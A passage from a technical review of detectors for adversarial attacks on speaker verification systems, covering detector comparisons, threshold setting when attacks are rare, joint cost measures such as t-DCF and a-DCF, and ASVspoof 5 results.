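None of these eight studies tested a binary classifier on the same recordings as its own detector, so we cannot tell from their scores which approach is better. CODA-OCC's EER of 11.2% is higher than the 6.34% of the better binary detector from 2024, but that detector was trained on the attack methods in its test, and the test contained no replayed audio. The vocoder's AUC of up to 0.999 is higher than either detector's, but it was measured on white-box attacks by a single method.

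Faint perturbations are a problem for both binary classifiers and score-change detectors, but a new attack method affects score-change detectors less. The learned mask trained without the third loss term had an EER on ECAPA-TDNN of 7.7% for the weakest BIM attack and 9.1% for the weakest Carlini-Wagner attack, although it was trained on neither. Li and colleagues' binary detector, trained on BIM, performed no better than chance on JSMA.

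The advantage can reverse with a new victim system. Li and colleagues' detector had an EER of 6.27% on attacks against a verifier absent from its training data, while score-change detectors performed close to chance on transferred attacks. The two tests also used different attacks, since Li and colleagues altered the MFCCs directly and kept the same attack method and strength throughout.

New kinds of genuine speech can cause false alarms in any of these detectors, but the plain one-class detector is affected most. The attack-naming network of Villalba and colleagues, trained on both genuine and adversarial speech, had a false alarm rate of only 5.9% after the speakers and the task changed. However, the source of the speech changed less in that test, from one collection of YouTube speech to another, so the result does not show that training on attacks prevents these false alarms.

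## Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

Detector tests usually contain at least as many adversarial utterances as genuine ones, but a bank's phone line would receive far more genuine calls than attacks. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are attacks, and screens them with the better of Joshi and colleagues' two detectors from 2024, which has an EER of 6.34%. At the equal-error threshold, the detector catches about 94 attacks but also flags 6.34% of the 99,900 genuine calls, or about 6,330. Only about one in 70 flagged calls is an attack.

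If π is the share of calls that are attacks, and P_miss and P_fa are the miss rate and the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

π(1 − P_miss) / [ π(1 − P_miss) + (1 − π)P_fa ]

If one in 1,000 inputs is an attack (π = 0.001), even a detector that catches every attack would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be actual attacks.

### The miss rate at a low false alarm rate

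The bank could raise the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of genuine callers, about 100 people. That also lets more attacks through, and neither the EER nor the AUC gives the number. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an EER of 6.34% would put the curves 3.05 standard deviations apart, with these results:

| False alarm rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
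|---|---|---|---|
| 6.34% | 94 | 6,330 | 1 in 69 |
| 1% | 77 | 1,000 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

Real scores may not follow these curves. The EER fixes only one point on the ROC curve, so at a false alarm rate of 0.1% this detector could catch anywhere from none to 94% of the attacks. The AUC hardly narrows that range, because false alarm rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the plot's width. If six of the 5,669 genuine utterances in Joshi and colleagues' test set outscored every attack, the detector would catch no attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but the AUC would fall by only about 0.001.

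Measuring such a low rate also takes a lot of genuine speech. Six false alarms in 5,669 utterances are consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.23%, or 50 to 230 false alarms on the bank's calls.

Research on score-change detectors more often includes results at fixed false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, Wu and colleagues' combination of six cleaning methods would catch about 95 of the bank's 100 attacks with about ten false alarms, but only if the attacks were white-box, like those it was tested on.

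### Weighing the two errors by cost

A bank can choose between thresholds by estimating what each kind of error costs. The expected cost per call is:

cost = C_miss × π × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − π) × P_fa

- C_miss is the loss from an attack that the detector misses.
- C_fa is the cost of flagging a genuine caller, such as staff time and annoyance.
- π is the share of attacks among the bank's calls, not in the test set.
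- P_miss and P_fa are the two error rates at the threshold in question.

Suppose a missed attack costs $1,000 and a false alarm $10. At the equal-error threshold, the cost per call is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.0634 + 10 × 0.999 × 0.0634 ≈ $0.70

At the threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate, where the bell curves give a miss rate of 51.4%, it is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.514 + 10 × 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ $0.52

The higher threshold, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, costs less than the equal-error threshold, although it misses eight times as many attacks. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate costs less than either, at $0.33, compared with $1.00 for having no detector. If a missed attack cost more than about $1,400, the equal-error threshold would be cheaper than the 0.1% threshold.

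The calculation is simpler if the detector score is a calibrated log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is under an attack than under genuine speech. The cheapest policy is then to flag a recording if its score exceeds

log [ C_fa(1 − π) / (C_miss π) ]

In the example this is log 9.99, or about 2.3, so the bank should flag a recording only if it is at least ten times as probable under an attack as without one. If attacks were ten times rarer, the required ratio would be about 100.

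### Setting the threshold in advance

With held-out recordings of both genuine and adversarial speech, a developer can measure the two error rates at many thresholds, calculate the expected cost of each threshold from the bank's costs and expected share of attacks, and pick the lowest. The developer can also use the held-out data to convert the scores into log likelihood ratios, often with logistic regression, and take the threshold from the formula.

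In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report the results of a challenge in which 53 teams built systems to detect synthetic speech. They stopped using EER as the main measure because real systems need a threshold in advance and the two errors are not equally important. They calculated each detector's cost at the best threshold for the test data, and again at a threshold set beforehand by a formula.

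Among detectors from teams allowed to use outside data, T45 had the lowest cost at its best threshold. At the preset threshold, it did no better than a dummy system that gives every recording the same answer. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so they were probably probabilities, but the preset threshold was meant for log likelihood ratios. Replacing each score y with log(y/(1 − y)) solved most of the problem.

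A developer without adversarial recordings can set the threshold from genuine speech. For example, to get a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer can score 100,000 genuine recordings and place the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The developer cannot estimate the miss rate this way.

A new microphone or source of speech can shift the scores of genuine recordings, so that either kind of threshold gives the wrong false alarm rate. For example, Wang and colleagues' CODA-OCC detector raised far more false alarms on YouTube speech than on audiobooks. The bank would notice such an increase from the number of alarms, and could use recent calls to reset a threshold that was based on genuine speech.

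But recent calls may include attacks. If the bank set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 100 of its 100,000 calls, about 42 of those in the bell-curve example would be attacks and 58 would be from genuine callers, so the threshold would be higher than intended. A threshold chosen by cost also depends on the miss rate, so resetting it properly requires new adversarial recordings made under the new conditions.

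A change of victim system is harder to notice because it alters the attacks but not the genuine speech. The false alarm rate stays the same while the miss rate may rise, as it did when Li and colleagues tested their i-vector detector on r-vector attacks. Setting the threshold on genuine speech does not prevent this. Using held-out attacks helps only if they resemble the new ones, so the developer should include attacks on several victim systems.

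Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* that recalibrating on a small amount of speech from the new conditions can help considerably. They saw no clear benefit in their early experiments, but they measured performance at the best possible threshold, which largely hides calibration errors.

Recalibration cannot fix a detector that ranks recordings badly. Wang, Delgado and colleagues tested four of the top five detectors from the same part of the challenge on other collections of speech. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 data, but above 10% in 19 of the 20 tests on these collections. No threshold can bring both error rates below the EER, so changing the threshold would not have restored the detectors' original performance.

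### Scoring the detector and the verifier together

A missed attack does harm only if the verifier then accepts it. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which covers both the detector and the verifier and accounts for true speakers, ordinary impostors and attackers. Papers on this measure use "miss" for rejecting genuine speech and "false alarm" for accepting an attack, the reverse of the usage here.

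Let F be the detector's false alarm rate and M its miss rate. Let R, I and A be the shares of true speakers the verifier rejects, ordinary impostors it accepts and attacks it accepts. If the detector comes first, the cost is:

t-DCF = π_true [ C₁F + C₂(1 − F)R ] + π_imp C₃(1 − F)I + π_att C₄MA

The three π values are the expected shares of each kind of caller. C₁ is the cost of the detector rejecting a true speaker, and C₂ is the cost of the verifier doing so. C₃ is the cost of accepting an impostor, and C₄ is the cost of accepting an attack. The last term multiplies M by A because an attack has to get past both systems.

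Multiplying the rates assumes that the detector and the verifier make errors independently. That is doubtful for adversarial perturbations, because faint ones are harder to detect but also fool the verifier less often. The attacks the detector misses may therefore succeed less often than average, in which case the formula overstates the harm they cause.

Kinnunen and colleagues applied the measure to a hypothetical bank, where accepting a fraudster costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. On data from the 2015 ASVspoof challenge, with one attack per 1,000 calls, a perfect detector lowered the cost by only about 3%, from 0.1709 to 0.1660. When 5% of calls were attacks, it lowered the cost from 0.4061 to 0.1601. When attacks are rare, most of the cost comes from the verifier's ordinary mistakes, so the choice between good detectors makes little difference.

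A badly placed threshold can still make a detector worse than having none. With the same ten-to-one costs and one attack per 1,000 calls, the simpler cost formula gives 0.064 per call for the detector with a 6.34% equal error rate, run at its equal-error threshold. Without a detector, the cost would be 0.010 per call, even if every attack succeeded.

*Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes the later form of the measure. For each kind of caller, it multiplies the share, the cost of an error and the error rate, then adds the results. The evaluator still has to choose the shares and costs in advance.

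The tandem EER avoids these choices. It uses the one pair of detector and verifier thresholds at which the rates of rejecting true speakers, accepting ordinary impostors and accepting attacks are all equal. It therefore doesn't depend on how many attacks the test contains, but, as *a-DCF* points out, it can't be adapted to a particular application.

Both tandem measures need separate scores from the detector and the verifier. The architecture-agnostic cost, or a-DCF, works for any system that produces one final score:

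a-DCF(t) = C_rej π_true P_rej(t) + C_imp π_imp P_imp(t) + C_att π_att P_att(t)

At threshold t, the whole system rejects a share P_rej of true speakers and accepts a share P_imp of ordinary impostors and a share P_att of attacks. ASVspoof 5 assumes that 5% of calls are attacks, 50 times the share in the bank example, and scales the result so that a system that accepts every call scores 1.

Tan and colleagues' system gives separate outputs for the three kinds of caller, so a bank can replace the assumed share of each kind with its own figures without retraining. The system's lowest a-DCF on ASVspoof 5 was about 0.60, slightly worse than the baseline systems' 0.58 to 0.59, but it did better on another data set, scoring 0.13 against 0.24.

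### Adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set includes 16 kinds of attack, seven of them adversarial and all absent from the training data. Unlike the adversarial attacks in earlier sections, these seven start from synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of filter that contributors applied to this speech, Malafide, which targets the detector, and Malacopula, which targets the verifier. The filtered speech is fairly poor in quality, so a listener might notice something wrong.

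The 2025 paper gives results for an ECAPA verifier, the AASIST detector and a system that combines their scores. A high EER for any of the three means the attack works well against it. The joint cost is the a-DCF at the best threshold.

| Synthetic speech | Filter | Verifier EER | Detector EER | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17, text-to-speech | None | 44.64% | 16.44% | 0.88 |
| A17 | Malafide | 34.28% | 50.02% | 0.74 |
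| A17 | Both | 41.12% | 42.85% | 0.78 |
| A22, text-to-speech | None | 27.52% | 17.63% | 0.64 |
| A22 | Malacopula | 37.14% | 27.48% | 0.72 |
| A25, voice conversion | None | 9.96% | 21.01% | 0.24 |
| A25 | Malacopula | 29.30% | 19.50% | 0.63 |
| A26, voice conversion | None | 15.77% | 31.35% | 0.38 |
| A26 | Malacopula | 34.68% | 27.60% | 0.70 |

The detector's EER alone would be misleading here. Malafide reduced the detector to chance performance on A17 speech, but the joint cost fell, presumably because the filter also made the voice a worse match for the target speaker. Malacopula made A25 speech slightly easier to detect, yet the joint cost more than doubled because the verifier accepted the voice more readily. The effect also depends on the system. For a single network that handles both detection and verification, Malafide raised the joint cost on A17 speech from 0.56 to 0.72.

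The other two adversarial attacks apply Malafide to synthetic speech from the development set. The detector's EERs on them were 33.70% and 32.78%. The verifier's EER rose from 16.97% to 27.13% under the second attack, probably because the evaluation set includes compressed audio. On uncompressed recordings, its EER was only 13.33%.

The 2026 results follow a similar pattern. Among the better half of the teams restricted to the challenge's training data, Malafide substantially raised the detection cost for A17 speech, while Malacopula had a smaller effect. On the joint task, Malacopula raised the median cost by more than 0.1. Teams that could use large pretrained speech models did much better. Their best joint cost was 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the restricted teams, and the gap between adversarial and other attacks narrowed, though adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect.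 All these costs were calculated with the best threshold for the test data, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

Research on adversarial perturbations of genuine speech has mostly used separate measures for the detector and the verifier. Li and colleagues reported accuracy and EER, Joshi and colleagues added AUC, and Wang and colleagues gave EER and AUC as their main results for CODA-OCC. Bai and colleagues measured their 2026 purifier mainly by the verifier's EER. FraudWhistler's accuracy comes closest to a joint measure because it also counts an attack as correctly handled when the verifier resists it, but it doesn't account for how rare attacks are. The field does not appear to have adopted the tandem cost, the tandem EER or the a-DCF from research on synthetic speech.
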